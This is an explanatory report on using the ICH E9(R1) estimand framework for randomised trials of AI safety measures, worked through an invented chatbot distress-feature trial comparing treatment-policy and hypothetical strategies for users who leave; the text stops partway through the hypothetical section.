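# Which estimand shows whether an AI safety measure reduces harm: hypothetical, composite and other strategies for users who leave and for unrelated harms

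## What a safety trial estimates, and the example used throughout

A randomised controlled trial is an experiment in which chance decides who gets the thing being tested. Medical researchers have long used such trials to learn what drugs do, and researchers now run them on AI systems too, mostly to see how access to a model changes what people can achieve. The same design can test an AI safety measure, meaning any feature, filter or model change whose effect on harm a developer wants to know. Some users get a chatbot with the measure, others get it without, and after some weeks the developer compares how many in each group came to harm.

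During the trial, some users switch the measure off, and some move to a different model, perhaps one with fewer safeguards. Others come to harm for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. The developer can count what happens to users who moved elsewhere, disregard it, or try to estimate what would have happened had they stayed. This choice can greatly change the trial's estimate and sometimes reverse its sign.

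A trial's estimand is the exact quantity the trial is meant to estimate, and researchers should define it before they collect data. Since 2019, drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies have shared a guideline for defining estimands, ICH E9(R1). It describes five strategies for handling events such as a patient stopping the drug, and each strategy defines a different causal effect. Using the guideline for trials of AI harm is a proposal, not established practice.

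### Randomisation and potential outcomes

Each user has two potential outcomes over the next twelve weeks, Y(1) with the measure and Y(0) without it. An outcome equals 1 if the user is harmed and 0 if not. Both outcomes are defined whichever arm of the trial the user is in. The effect of the measure on the user is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the measure prevents a harm, 1 if it causes one, and 0 if it makes no difference. Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, so nobody can observe the effect on an individual user.

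Averages are another matter. Drury, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, list three conditions under which a trial can recover the average effect. Under consistency, the outcome that researchers see in a user's actual arm is the potential outcome for that arm. Positivity means that every user had some chance of landing in either arm. Exchangeability means that the arm a user gets has nothing to do with the user's potential outcomes. A coin toss delivers the last two by design. Users in the measure arm are then a fair sample of all users, and their average harm can stand in for the average of Y(1) over everybody, including the people who never had the measure. With A for the arm (1 for the measure, 0 for control) and E for an average:

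E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]

The left side concerns two imagined worlds. The right side is something a developer can count.

Without the coin toss, the equation can easily fail. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that people who choose to use AI tend to be more skilled or more motivated than others, so comparing adopters with non-adopters attributes the effects of skill and motivation to the tool. A distress feature that users turn on for themselves would have the opposite problem, since the people who turn it on may be the ones who are already struggling.

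Randomisation balances the arms when users are assigned, but it does not guarantee balance between groups that form afterwards. If some users leave the chatbot in week one, the measure may have affected who left, so those who remain in the measure arm may differ from those who remain in the control arm.

Bretz (2017), *How the ICH E9 addendum around estimands may impact our clinical trials*, a talk by a member of the group that drafted E9(R1), uses three imaginary patients to show the difficulty. Each could take either a drug or a placebo. Patient 1 would stay on either treatment and score 9 on the drug and 8 on placebo, so the effect is 1. Patient 2 would score 7 on placebo but would stop taking the drug, perhaps because of side effects, and Bretz writes the effect as a question mark minus 7. Patient 3 would score 7 on the drug, but on placebo would get no relief, stop, take a rescue medicine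 and score 6. Bretz writes this effect as 7 − 6 = 1, followed by three question marks. Part of that 6 is due to the rescue medicine, and even someone who knew both of this patient's outcomes would have to decide whether to count that part.

### Estimand, estimator and estimate

The glossary of *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, in the US Food and Drug Administration's 2021 edition, distinguishes the estimand, the estimator and the estimate. The estimand is the treatment effect that the trial is meant to measure. It compares, across a whole population, what the outcomes would be for the same people under each treatment. The estimator is the method of analysis used to calculate that effect from the data, and the estimate is the resulting number. For example, a developer might choose as the estimand the difference in twelve-week risk of harm between giving every user the measure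 and giving it to none. The estimator could be the share of users harmed in the measure arm minus the share harmed in the control arm. If those shares were 2.5% and 3%, the estimate would be −0.5 percentage points.

The words are worth separating because a calculation can be sound and still answer a question that nobody asked. Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2025), in *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, describe two made-up trials of one internet programme for depression. Both trials recruit the same kind of patient, use a waiting-list control and measure symptoms with the same questionnaire after eight weeks. Trial A collects symptom scores only while people are using the programme. It fills in the missing final scores of those who quit with a statistical model fitted only to data from people who were still using it. Trial B collects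 final scores from everyone, including those who quit. Trial A therefore estimates what the effect would be if some "magical" device kept every patient on the programme, while trial B estimates the effect when some people quit. Both could report "the effect of the programme at eight weeks", and a reader who did not work through the methods would take the two numbers for rival answers to one question. Recruiting more patients would not remove the difference, because the trials estimate different effects.

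This is why E9(R1) requires trial planners to set the objective first, then define the estimand, then choose a design and an estimator that fit it. The last step is a sensitivity analysis, which keeps the estimand fixed and changes the assumptions behind the calculation to check whether the estimate stays about the same.

### The trouble with "intention to treat" and "per protocol"

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) has brought drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry together since 1990 to write common technical guidelines, according to *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective*. Its guideline on trial statistics, E9, dates from 1998. The "R1" marks a revision, made as an addendum. ICH took up the subject in 2014, published a draft in 2017 and adopted the final text, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*,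 on 20 November 2019.

The problem was largely with labels. The 1998 guideline rested on the intention-to-treat principle, under which statisticians analyse people in the arm to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they kept to the treatment. Statisticians usually paired this with a per-protocol analysis, which includes only the people who followed the protocol. Most trial reports used one label or the other, but readers could not reliably tell from either what the trial had estimated.

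*The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that compared the asthma drug dupilumab with placebo on lung function at week 12. The analysts treated every measurement after a patient stopped treatment or needed rescue treatment as missing, and filled the gaps with a model based on patients who had carried on. The trial therefore estimated the effect of dupilumab if everyone kept taking it and nobody took rescue treatment. The analysis was called "intention to treat", which a reader would naturally take to mean the effect whether or not patients stopped taking the drug or needed rescue treatment. The FDA edition distinguishes three things that people had bundled into that term: including all the relevant patients, keeping them in the arm they were randomly assigned to, and continuing to follow them and use their data after they stop treatment. The label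 was partly accurate, because the analysis did the first two but not the third.

Regulators and companies could also argue about a trial without noticing that they were asking different questions. Bretz recalls the review of dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug whose trial measured the change in long-term blood sugar over 24 weeks. The company proposed to exclude data collected after patients started rescue medication, while the FDA's reviewer preferred to include all of it. The company wanted to know what dapagliflozin would do if no one took rescue medication. The FDA was comparing dapagliflozin plus rescue with control plus rescue. They disagreed about the estimand but had no word for it. For years statisticians had argued over such cases as a question of how best to handle "missing data", although some of the data were not missing. In Bretz's words, the meaning of intention to treat "had become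 obscured".

The per-protocol label had a worse problem, because the analysis behind it often compares unlike people. Patients who keep taking an unpleasant drug for six months are a different group of people from those who keep taking a placebo. Drury and colleagues cite this worry as one motive for the addendum, along with a 2010 report in which the US National Research Council criticised how trials handled missing data. The label is also ambiguous. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) points out that many people take the per-protocol effect to be the effect among those who adhered, when it is properly the effect there would have been if everybody had adhered. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* (Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues, 2026) notes that adherence may mean taking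 the assigned drug, following a broader treatment plan, or following the protocol's procedures.

### Attributes, intercurrent events and the five strategies

An estimand in E9(R1) has four attributes. The treatment attribute describes the conditions being compared, which in a safety trial could be a chatbot with a distress feature and the same chatbot without it. The population is the people the question is about. The variable is what the trial records for each person, such as whether they had a crisis within twelve weeks. The population-level summary combines these records into one comparison, for example a difference between two risks.

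Kahan and colleagues and Drury and colleagues both list a fifth attribute, the handling of intercurrent events, though Hernán and colleagues doubt that the guideline intended one. The 2017 draft had no separate entry for treatment, and its drafters added one after critics pointed out how much depended on it. The number of attributes matters little, since a decision about an intercurrent event often changes one of the other four anyway.

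The guideline defines an intercurrent event as one that happens after treatment begins and can "affect either the interpretation or the existence of the measurements" that the question calls for. If a patient stops taking a drug, their later blood pressure can still be measured, but it has to be interpreted differently because it now reflects life without the drug. If the patient dies, there is no later blood pressure to measure. Under the FDA edition, such events are not defects of a trial. People stop taking drugs in ordinary life too, and a question about a drug's effect is incomplete until someone has decided how to handle these events.

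The guideline offers five strategies for that decision. Below, each is applied to leaving, which means that a user switches the safety measure off or moves to another model during the trial.

- The treatment policy strategy counts all outcomes, whether or not the user left, and so measures the effect of assignment to the measure.
- The hypothetical strategy asks what the outcomes would have been in a stated scenario in which nobody left.
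- The composite strategy makes leaving part of the outcome, as in "harmed or left".
- The while-on-treatment strategy counts outcomes only up to the moment of leaving.
- The principal stratum strategy restricts the effect to users with a particular pattern of behaviour across both arms, such as those who would stay in either.

Each strategy applies to one type of event, so one estimand may use several. Kahan and colleagues describe FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Some patients have their operation cancelled after randomisation, so neither method can help them. The investigators chose a principal stratum strategy for cancellation, which limits the estimand to patients who would have surgery under either assignment, and a treatment policy strategy for departures from the monitoring procedure.

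The framework has knowledgeable critics. Keene and colleagues were responding to a 2026 article by Troxel and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which argued that journals should print only treatment policy results in the main text and move the rest to supplements. Hernán and colleagues have different objections. They argue that some of the five strategies are really estimators, because they describe what to do with data, and that others define effects no decision maker could use. Their more basic objection is to the idea of an intercurrent event, and it comes up as soon as anyone tries to classify the events of an AI trial.

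### Sorting the events of an AI trial

Leaving fits the definition. If a user moves to another company's model in week two and has a crisis in week nine, a trial can still record the crisis, but that outcome also reflects the other model. E9(R1) gives stopping treatment and switching treatment as standard examples, and leaving is equivalent to both.

It is hard to decide when a user has left. Heinrich and colleagues met this problem in internet therapy, the nearest precedent in medicine to a chatbot feature. Where a programme releases its modules in sequence, a patient who stops logging in has discontinued. Where people pick their own modules and dose, as chatbot users nearly always do, it is less clear who has discontinued. A protocol would have to set a threshold. One evening with a rival chatbot is probably like one missed pill, which E9(R1) allows a trial to ignore if it would not change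 the meaning of the outcome. The reason for leaving may also matter. The guideline lets a trial treat stopping because of side effects and stopping because the drug failed as different events, if investigators record the reasons accurately. A developer could likewise separate users who left because the distress feature annoyed them from users who left because the subscription price went up.

Hernán and colleagues object that E9(R1) has people list intercurrent events before they have defined the treatment. In their example, the treatment is a plan to take semaglutide and to stop or switch if serious adverse events arise. A patient who stops because of such an event has followed the plan, but one who stops out of dislike for the doctor has not. The same reasoning applies to a feature with an off switch. If the product on trial is "a distress feature that users may turn off", then turning it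 off is part of the treatment, and there may be no intercurrent event to address. E9(R1) partly accommodates this objection by allowing the treatment attribute to include foreseeable changes, such as a background therapy "dosed as required". It is sensible for a developer to write down the full treatment first, including the off switch, and then ask which intercurrent events remain. Moving to a competitor's model will usually be one of them, because few developers would describe it as part of their own product.

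E9(R1) classes loss of contact as missing data, which is a problem for the analysis and not for the definition of the effect. For example, a user may stop answering the trial's questionnaires and appear in no record that the researchers can reach, so the researchers don't know whether the user had a crisis. Often a user deletes the app and is never heard from again, and the researchers should then record both an intercurrent event and missing data. A developer that learns of harm only through its own app will lose contact with every user who leaves. This gap matters if the estimand uses the treatment policy strategy, which counts harm after leaving, but not if it uses the while-on-treatment strategy, which counts only harm before leaving.

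An incident after deployment, such as a user's crisis, is normally the outcome that the trial counts, not an intercurrent event. It becomes an intercurrent event only when it changes what follows. Suppose the developer suspends a user's account after a crisis. If the variable is whether the user had any crisis within twelve weeks, the answer is already yes and the suspension does not change it. If the variable is the number of crises, or a distress score in week twelve, the data after the suspension describe a person without the chatbot, and the trial needs a strategy for handling them. A suspension for some other reason, before any crisis, is an intercurrent event under all of these variables.

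A control user who gets the feature by another route has had an intercurrent event, like a placebo patient who obtains the real drug. If the developer updates the model in both arms halfway through the trial, it is easier to include the update in the definition of the treatment, as "the feature, on whichever version of the model is current". Death from an unrelated cause is a competing event because it makes a later crisis impossible.

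### Proposals to use the guideline outside drug trials

Medicines regulators in Europe, the United States, Canada, China and several other places now require estimands in applications, according to Kahan and colleagues. The estimand framework is used much less outside drug research. Heinrich and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers on internet therapy still made little use of it, even though some participants quit in every trial.

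A writer with a background in public health has made this suggestion directly for AI, in an essay on an online forum that began as a writing sample for a fellowship application. The essay is about human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes what people can do. It argues that AI safety has no agreed standards for such trials and should borrow medicine's, including a checklist for protocols, another for reports, and E9 with its addendum for the statistics. It briefly says that estimands would let researchers state objectives and endpoints without ambiguity, and would help most where a study registers its analysis plan in advance. The author concedes that clinical standards may not always transfer. The essay supports the general idea but does not work through a case or discuss trials of harm.

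The fullest set of rules for AI trials, the 33 guidelines from Kelly and colleagues, does not use E9(R1). For people who do not use the AI as assigned, they ask for an intention-to-treat analysis as the main result, with the complier average causal effect as a "sensitivity check". This is the effect among people who would use the AI if given it and go without if not. Under E9(R1), it is not a sensitivity check, because it is a different estimand. The two estimates can differ widely even when both are correct, and their agreement would not show that the assumptions behind either were sound. In an appendix, Kelly and colleagues do call the two effects distinct and ask researchers to report them separately. AI evaluation therefore already makes the distinction that E9(R1) draws, but does not yet have settled terms for it.

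### A distress feature and three hidden types of user

The example throughout this report is an invented trial of a developer's chatbot feature that detects distress in a conversation and directs the user to human help. The trial randomly assigns 10,000 users to an arm with the feature and 10,000 to a control arm with the same chatbot without it. It follows everyone for 12 weeks, including those who leave. Harm means a crisis that needs emergency care. The variable is whether a user has such a crisis within the 12 weeks, and the summary is the difference in risk between the arms, in percentage points.

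Each arm contains the same mix of three types of user, who differ in what they would do with and without the measure. The figures in brackets are the numbers of users harmed.

| Type of user | Users per arm | In the control arm | In the measure arm | Risk if they stayed: control | Risk if they stayed: measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in either arm | 7,000 | Stay; 2% harmed (140) | Stay; 1% harmed (70) | 2% | 1% |
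| Driven away by the measure | 2,000 | Stay; 4% harmed (80) | Leave for a less guarded model; 6% harmed (120) | 4% | 2% |
| Leave in either arm | 1,000 | Leave; 5% harmed (50) | Leave; 5% harmed (50) | 4% | 2% |

The feature halves the risk of a crisis for anyone who keeps it, as 7,000 users do. It drives away another 2,000, whose risk in the control arm is 4%, compared with 2% for the 7,000. This difference is at least plausible, because a feature that reacts to distress will interrupt distressed people most often. If these 2,000 users had stayed, the feature would have reduced their risk to 2%. Instead, they move to a model with weaker safeguards, and their risk rises to 6%. The last 1,000 users leave whichever arm they are in, so the feature never affects them.

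The last two columns matter only for people who leave. They describe what would happen if the person stayed, which occurs in neither arm of the trial for the 1,000 who would leave whichever arm they were in. The example includes no users of a possible fourth type, who would leave the plain chatbot but stay with one that had the feature, perhaps because it made them feel looked after.

No one running the trial could draw up this table. In the control arm they would see 1,000 users leave and 9,000 stay, but they could not identify the 2,000 stayers whom the feature would have driven off. In the measure arm they would see 3,000 leave, but they could not tell which of them would have left anyway. The 9,000 who stay in the control arm and the 7,000 who stay in the measure arm are different mixtures of people, so the two groups are not comparable, even though users were randomly assigned to the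 arms.

The example makes two simplifications to keep the arithmetic short. First, all users who leave do so at the very start, before any harm, so any crisis they have comes after they leave. Second, the counts are expected values. In a real trial, the 140 might easily be 130 or 150. With risks of two or three per cent in arms of this size, the standard error of the difference between the arms would be about 0.2 percentage points, which is enough to hide a small effect. A larger trial would reduce that error but not the differences between estimands, because those are differences in the expected values.

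## Treatment policy: the effect of giving users the measure, whatever they do next

Turning the distress feature on for everybody will change the number of crises both through what the feature does in conversation and through which users it drives away. The treatment policy strategy measures the combined effect by counting every crisis within the twelve weeks, whether or not the user had left by then.

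In symbols the estimand is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], the average effect from the previous section, with leaving folded into each outcome. Let L(1) equal 1 if a user would leave when given the measure and 0 if the user would stay, and let L(0) record the same for the control arm. Y(1) is then short for Y(1, L(1)), the outcome with the measure and with whatever leaving the measure leads to. Written out, the estimand is

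E[Y(1, L(1))] − E[Y(0, L(0))]

The treatment policy strategy does not hold L fixed. If the feature irritates a user into moving to another model, the move and its consequences are effects of the feature. Leaving is then "part of the treatments being compared", in the words of the FDA edition. The comparison is between the chatbot with the feature and the plain chatbot, each together with anything the user turns to afterwards.

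### Seventy crises prevented, forty caused

| Type of user | Harmed in the control arm | Harmed in the measure arm | Difference | Contribution to the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in either arm | 140 | 70 | −70 | −0.7 points |
| Driven away by the measure | 80 | 120 | +40 | +0.4 points |
| Leave in either arm | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All 10,000 | 270 | 240 | −30 | −0.3 points |

The risk falls from 2.7% to 2.4%, a drop of 0.3 percentage points, or one fewer crisis for every 333 users given the feature. This is the net effect of preventing 70 crises among people who keep the feature and causing 40 among people it drives away. The feature was not running when the 120 people in the second row had their crises, and none of them would appear in the developer's incident logs. But this group would have had only 80 crises on the plain chatbot, so the feature caused the other 40.

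The trial's results would show only the 240 and the 270, not the 70 and the 40. They would also show that 30% of users left in the measure arm and 10% in the control arm, which is at least a warning. The FDA edition suggests reporting a second estimand for the intercurrent event alongside any treatment policy estimate.

Social networks offer a rough precedent for harm that moves elsewhere. Earlier studies had found less hate speech on Reddit after it banned communities. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied how four waves of Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020 affected Voat, a Reddit clone with little moderation. Toxicity doubled in six general-interest Voat communities on subjects such as gaming and technology. The evidence is loose, because the researchers could not identify the people Reddit had displaced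 and counted anyone who first posted after a ban as an arrival. But it points to a harm that the treatment policy strategy leaves out. The estimand covers harm to the trial's own users wherever they go, but not harm they cause to others there. Some of the people who met the extra toxicity had been on Voat all along, and in a trial they would belong to neither arm. Harm to others is probably small when the conversations are private ones with a chatbot.

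### Why randomisation is nearly enough

Because users are assigned at random, the average harm in each arm estimates what the average would be if all users were assigned to that arm. This calculation doesn't use L. For this estimand, the analyst only needs to know whether each of the 20,000 people had a crisis, not who left, why they left, or whether those who left were more distressed to begin with.

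It is hard to know that for all 20,000. Staff on a hospital trial can telephone a patient who has stopped taking the tablets, but a chatbot company usually learns about its users through the chatbot, so it loses track of them when they leave. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites two studies of Reddit bans, one in which about 15% of the affected users left for good and another in which about 20% of accounts became inactive. Reddit's own data doesn't show what happened to those users afterwards. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) searched Voat for talk of moving. It could not match accounts across the two sites, so it could not establish that any particular person had moved, and Voat was only one of the places they might have gone. Unlike Voat's posts, conversations with a rival's chatbot are not public, so a chatbot company could not search them in the same way.

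Suppose the developer of the distress feature doesn't know the outcomes of users who leave, 3,000 in the measure arm and 1,000 in the control arm. If it assumes that they had the same risk as the users who stayed in their arm, it will estimate a risk of 1.0% with the measure and 2.4% without it. That is a reduction of 1.4 percentage points, almost five times the true effect. The FDA edition warns that this assumption "will often be implausible".

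A tipping point analysis finds the value of the missing outcomes at which the conclusion would change. Suppose the developer knows that the control arm had 270 crises in total. The measure arm had 70 known crises, so the benefit disappears if the 3,000 leavers had 200 crises among them, a risk of 6.7%. Their actual risk in the example is 5.7%, so whether the feature helped on balance depends on one percentage point of risk among users the developer cannot observe.

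### Following people who have left

A user who deletes the app has no missing outcome if researchers still receive their hospital records, but a user who chats every day has one if they ignore the surveys and refuse access to their medical records. Whether an unrecorded outcome counts as missing also depends on the estimand. *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* illustrates this with PIONEER 1, a diabetes trial in which some patients took rescue medication. Measurements not recorded after that are missing under a treatment policy strategy but irrelevant under a hypothetical one.

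Researchers have to get users' consent to follow-up at enrolment, before any of them leave. *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies* (Fleming, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the protocol distinguish stopping the treatment from withdrawing from the study, and accepts only death or a valid withdrawal of consent as a reason to stop following someone. For a chatbot, this means that deleting the app or cancelling the subscription must not end a person's participation, so researchers need a way to reach people outside the app.

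Email or telephone surveys can follow users who leave, but health records are better for tracking crises that need emergency care, because these normally leave a hospital record whichever chatbot the person was using. *Post-trial follow-up methodology in large randomised controlled trials*, a review of how trials trace participants after the main trial period, found that 52% of trials used electronic record linkage, 26% telephone interviews and 19% postal questionnaires. Nearly half used more than one method. Linkage worked best in places with good central registries, such as Sweden and Scotland, and some North American participants could be traced only with a specific health ID number. Linkage would be patchy for a chatbot with users in dozens of countries, and many accounts do not include even a real name. People who agree to share their medical records with an AI company may also differ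 from its other users, in which case the trial estimates the effect for people like them.

Researchers should try to keep people in the study, but not try to keep them using the feature. The FDA edition cautions that steps to prevent intercurrent events that would normally occur make a trial less like ordinary practice. For example, an email coaxing users to turn the feature back on would change L, which is part of what the trial is measuring.

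Even with a respectable response rate, a survey of people who left can mislead if those who had a crisis are less likely to reply. Suppose the developer surveys everyone who left, and 60% of those who had no crisis reply but only 30% of those who had one. Among those who reply, the crisis rate would be 2.9% in the measure arm and 2.6% in the control arm, while the true rates among all leavers are 5.7% and 5%. If the developer assumes that leavers who didn't reply had the same risk as those who did, it will estimate a fall in overall risk of 0.9 percentage points, about three times the real one. The error favours the measure because the measure arm has three times as many leavers, so underestimating their risk lowers that arm's overall estimate more.

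Statisticians call this way of filling gaps "retrieved dropout". Bell, Drury and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation methods for estimands using the treatment policy strategy*, tested it in simulations based on PIONEER 1. When few people supply data after the intercurrent event, the estimates become very imprecise and the models can be hard to fit. The alternative is to assume what happened to the people whose data are missing, which gives a precise estimate that may be wrong.

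### How many users the trial needs

*Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, gives an approximate formula for comparing two risks, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄. The number of users needed in each arm is

n = [1.960 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.960 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.842 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. For 2.4% against 2.7%, the numerator is about 0.390 and the denominator is 0.003², or 0.000009, which gives about 43,000 users per arm. The trial in the example, with 10,000 per arm, would have about 27% power. Kelly and colleagues want a stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims about AI, which would raise the requirement to about 73,500 per arm.

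A developer could easily plan a much smaller trial than it needs by using an effect size from a study with a different estimand, a mistake the FDA edition warns against. Suppose the developer first tests the feature on volunteers who never turn it off, and their risk halves from 2% to 1%. The formula then gives only 2,300 users per arm. In a trial of that size with ordinary users, who can leave, the chance of detecting the 0.3-point difference is about one in ten.

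Leaving reduces power in drug trials too, though usually less. *Assessing the Impact of Intercurrent Events on Power and Sample Size* (Bratton, Guillard and colleagues, 2026) reworks a trial of mepolizumab, a drug for nasal polyps, that followed about 200 patients per arm for a year. The trial's planners expected 40% of the placebo patients and 25% of the mepolizumab patients to need surgery, which gave 90% power. But 17% of the placebo patients and 11% of the mepolizumab patients stopped treatment early. In the paper's pessimistic case, those who stopped mepolizumab returned immediately to the placebo group's risk. Power was then 85%, and restoring it to 90% would take 225 patients per arm. A user who leaves the distress feature ends up above the control risk of 4%, because the other model raises it to 6%. The paper's formulas also assume that people who stop treatment were at no greater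 risk than others beforehand, which is not true in the distress-feature example.

### The case for counting everyone

Fleming and colleagues defended treatment policy because they kept seeing trial plans that cited E9(R1) as grounds for discarding data. They object to using anything that happens after randomisation to decide whose outcomes count, since that can undo the balance between the arms. Three of the seven authors work at the FDA.

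Their illustration is an imaginary trial in which three quarters of the patients are vigorous and a quarter are frail, and nobody can readily tell them apart at the start. The drug's only effect is to harm the frail patients, who soon stop taking it and keep getting worse. If the analysts stop counting a patient's outcomes when treatment stops, they compare mostly vigorous patients on the drug with a mixture of both kinds on control, and they miss the harm. The distress feature closely fits this example, with the 2,000 users it drives away corresponding to the frail patients.

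They also have a good argument, since people often stop a treatment because something is already going wrong. In EXSCEL, a trial of the diabetes drug exenatide, patients who stopped treatment had heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events over the next 30 days at roughly five to ten times the rate of patients who continued. The same could easily be true of someone who stops using a chatbot in the middle of a bad week.

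They also argue that the treatment policy effect is useful for making decisions. Doctors decide whether to prescribe a drug, but not whether the patient will keep taking it, so they need to know the effect of prescribing it. A developer deciding whether to turn a feature on by default is in much the same position. For the same reason, Fleming and colleagues prefer a control arm that gets the current standard of care. The equivalent here is the chatbot as the developer now ships it, with its existing safeguards.

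They allow rare exceptions when the reason for excluding data is unrelated to the treatment and to anyone's knowledge of who got it. One example is follow-up that was cut short at Ukrainian hospitals after February 2022. A government order that blocked every chatbot in a country for a month might also qualify, but a user's annoyance with the feature would not.

E9(R1) supports the treatment policy strategy less strongly. The FDA edition presents it partly as a fallback for cases where another estimand would be of greater interest but nobody can agree on a reliable way to estimate that estimand.

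### Does leaving "dilute" the effect?

Critics usually object that treatment policy dilutes a treatment's true effect by averaging in people who stopped taking it. The distress feature halves the risk for anyone who keeps it, but the trial reports that risk fell by only a ninth, from 2.7% to 2.4%.

Keene, Wright and Fletcher, who all work in or for the pharmaceutical industry, make the complaint more carefully in *Commentary on Fleming et al* (2025). They point out that treatment policy measures the effect of being assigned a treatment, not of receiving it. If a patient gives up on a useless drug and recovers on a good one, the recovery counts in favour of the useless drug. In the example, by contrast, crises that happen on a competitor's model count against the feature.

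Their distinction is correct, but the estimate is still a valid measure of the effect of giving users the feature. "Dilution" is a fair word for the 1,000 users who leave in either arm, because they add nothing to the difference between the arms and pull the average effect towards zero. The 2,000 users whom the feature drives away could reverse the effect if there were more of them or if the other model were worse. Dilution cannot do that, so the word does not fit them. Treating their 40 extra crises as noise would leave out a harm that the developer caused by adding the feature.

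The complaint is stronger when users leave in a way that only the trial makes possible. During a trial, someone who dislikes the feature may be able to open a second account and be assigned to the control arm, which is no longer possible once every account has the feature. The complaint is also strong when a developer hopes to show that loosening a safeguard does no harm, because people who leave both arms for the same rival make the arms look alike.

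Fleming and colleagues are less convincing when they say that treatment policy avoids strong, untestable assumptions. Keene and colleagues reply that this holds only while the data are nearly complete. Once people are lost to follow-up, the analyst has to guess how they fared on whatever they took up next, which is harder than guessing how they would have fared on the original treatment. In a second reply, *A Causal Perspective on "Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies"*, Morris, Ocampo and colleagues (2026) call for weighing an estimand's relevance against the assumptions it needs. For a developer with access to hospital records, that comparison favours treatment policy. A developer with only its own app's data would have to guess the outcomes of 4,000 people to estimate a difference of 30 crises.

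### The effect depends on the competition

Keene and colleagues also point out that the treatments patients turn to after stopping a drug change over time and differ between countries, so the "policy" in treatment policy may not be repeatable elsewhere. This problem is worse for AI than for medicine because chatbot users turn to whichever rival models are available that month.

In the example, the result depends heavily on the risk that the 2,000 driven-away users face on the model they move to. If that risk is r per cent and everything else is as in the table, the effect of the feature in percentage points is 0.2r − 1.5. At the assumed 6%, this gives the fall of 0.3 points. If the other model were no more dangerous to these users than the plain chatbot, r would be 4, the fall would be 0.7 points, and about 7,350 users per arm would be enough to detect it. At 7.5% the feature has no benefit,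 and at 9% it raises the risk by 0.3 points. A competitor could therefore more than double the feature's measured benefit by improving its own safeguards, without any change to the feature.

The estimate is still worth keeping, because the people who moved did face those risks. But researchers should date it and record where users went, as far as users will say. Kelly and colleagues similarly ask that every AI trial state the population, setting and system to which its finding applies.

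A developer that ran the trial with enough users, followed nearly all of them and found these risks could say, "In spring 2026, with the rival models then available, giving users this feature lowered their twelve-week risk of a crisis needing emergency care from 2.7% to 2.4%, including crises that occurred after they switched it off or moved to another model." It could not conclude from this estimate that the feature halves the risk for people who keep it, or that it made no group of users worse off.

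## Hypothetical: the effect if users had not left

The treatment policy estimate of 0.3 points combines the distress feature's effect in conversation with what happens to the people it drives away. A developer deciding whether to repair or scrap the feature would want to know its effect on people who have it switched on. For this purpose, the hypothetical strategy defines the effect using the outcomes users would have had in a stated scenario in which they did not leave.

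Let Y(a, 0) be a user's outcome in arm a if the user does not leave. With nobody leaving in either arm, the estimand is

E[Y(1, 0)] − E[Y(0, 0)]

The hypothetical strategy sets leaving to 0 for everyone, while the treatment policy strategy keeps the value each arm produces, L(1) or L(0). Setting it to 0 changes nothing for users who stayed, but for those who left, Y(a, 0) never occurred, and the analyst has to infer it from other people.

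### Why would they have stayed?

The description "if users had not left" is incomplete because the effect depends on why they would have stayed. The table gives the number of crises per 10,000 users in two scenarios.

| Type of user | Nobody leaves: control | Nobody leaves: measure | Feature drives nobody away: control | Feature drives nobody away: measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in either arm | 140 | 70 | 140 | 70 |
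| Driven away by the measure | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Leave in either arm | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| All 10,000 | 260 | 130 | 270 | 160 |

If nobody leaves in either arm, the risk is 1.3% with the feature and 2.6% without it, a fall of 1.3 percentage points. The feature halves the risk for anyone who keeps it, and here everyone does. The control arm has 10 fewer crises than in the real trial, because the 1,000 users who left the plain chatbot in that trial would have been safer staying on it than using the models they moved to. Simulated users cannot leave, so a test on them measures the effect in this scenario.

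In the other scenario the feature drives nobody away, but people who would have left the plain chatbot still leave. Each user in the measure arm then does what the same user would have done in the control arm, so the estimand is

E[Y(1, L(0))] − E[Y(0, L(0))]

The risk falls from 2.7% to 1.6%, or by 1.1 percentage points. *tteICE* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that estimates both kinds of effect for time-to-event outcomes. For the scenario in which some users leave, the software sets the rate of the intercurrent event in the treatment arm to the rate in the control arm, so the analyst does not have to specify which individuals would have had the event.

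The 1.1 points is probably more useful to a developer. The scenario in which the feature drives nobody away describes a better version of the feature, one that helps just as much without annoying anyone. No product matches the scenario in which nobody leaves at all, because no company can stop people from using another company's chatbot. Stensrud and Dukes (2021), in *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events*, report that investigators who ask how a treatment works usually have such an improved treatment in mind.

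A redesign is more likely to keep some of the 2,000 driven-away users than all of them. If it keeps a share s, risk falls by 0.3 + 0.8s points, or 0.7 points if it keeps half. Each additional 100 users it keeps means four fewer crises. For treatments that people follow more or less closely in a trial than in ordinary life, *Chasing Shadows* (Vansteelandt and Van Lancker, 2024) similarly recommends estimating the effect at the level of non-adherence expected in practice.

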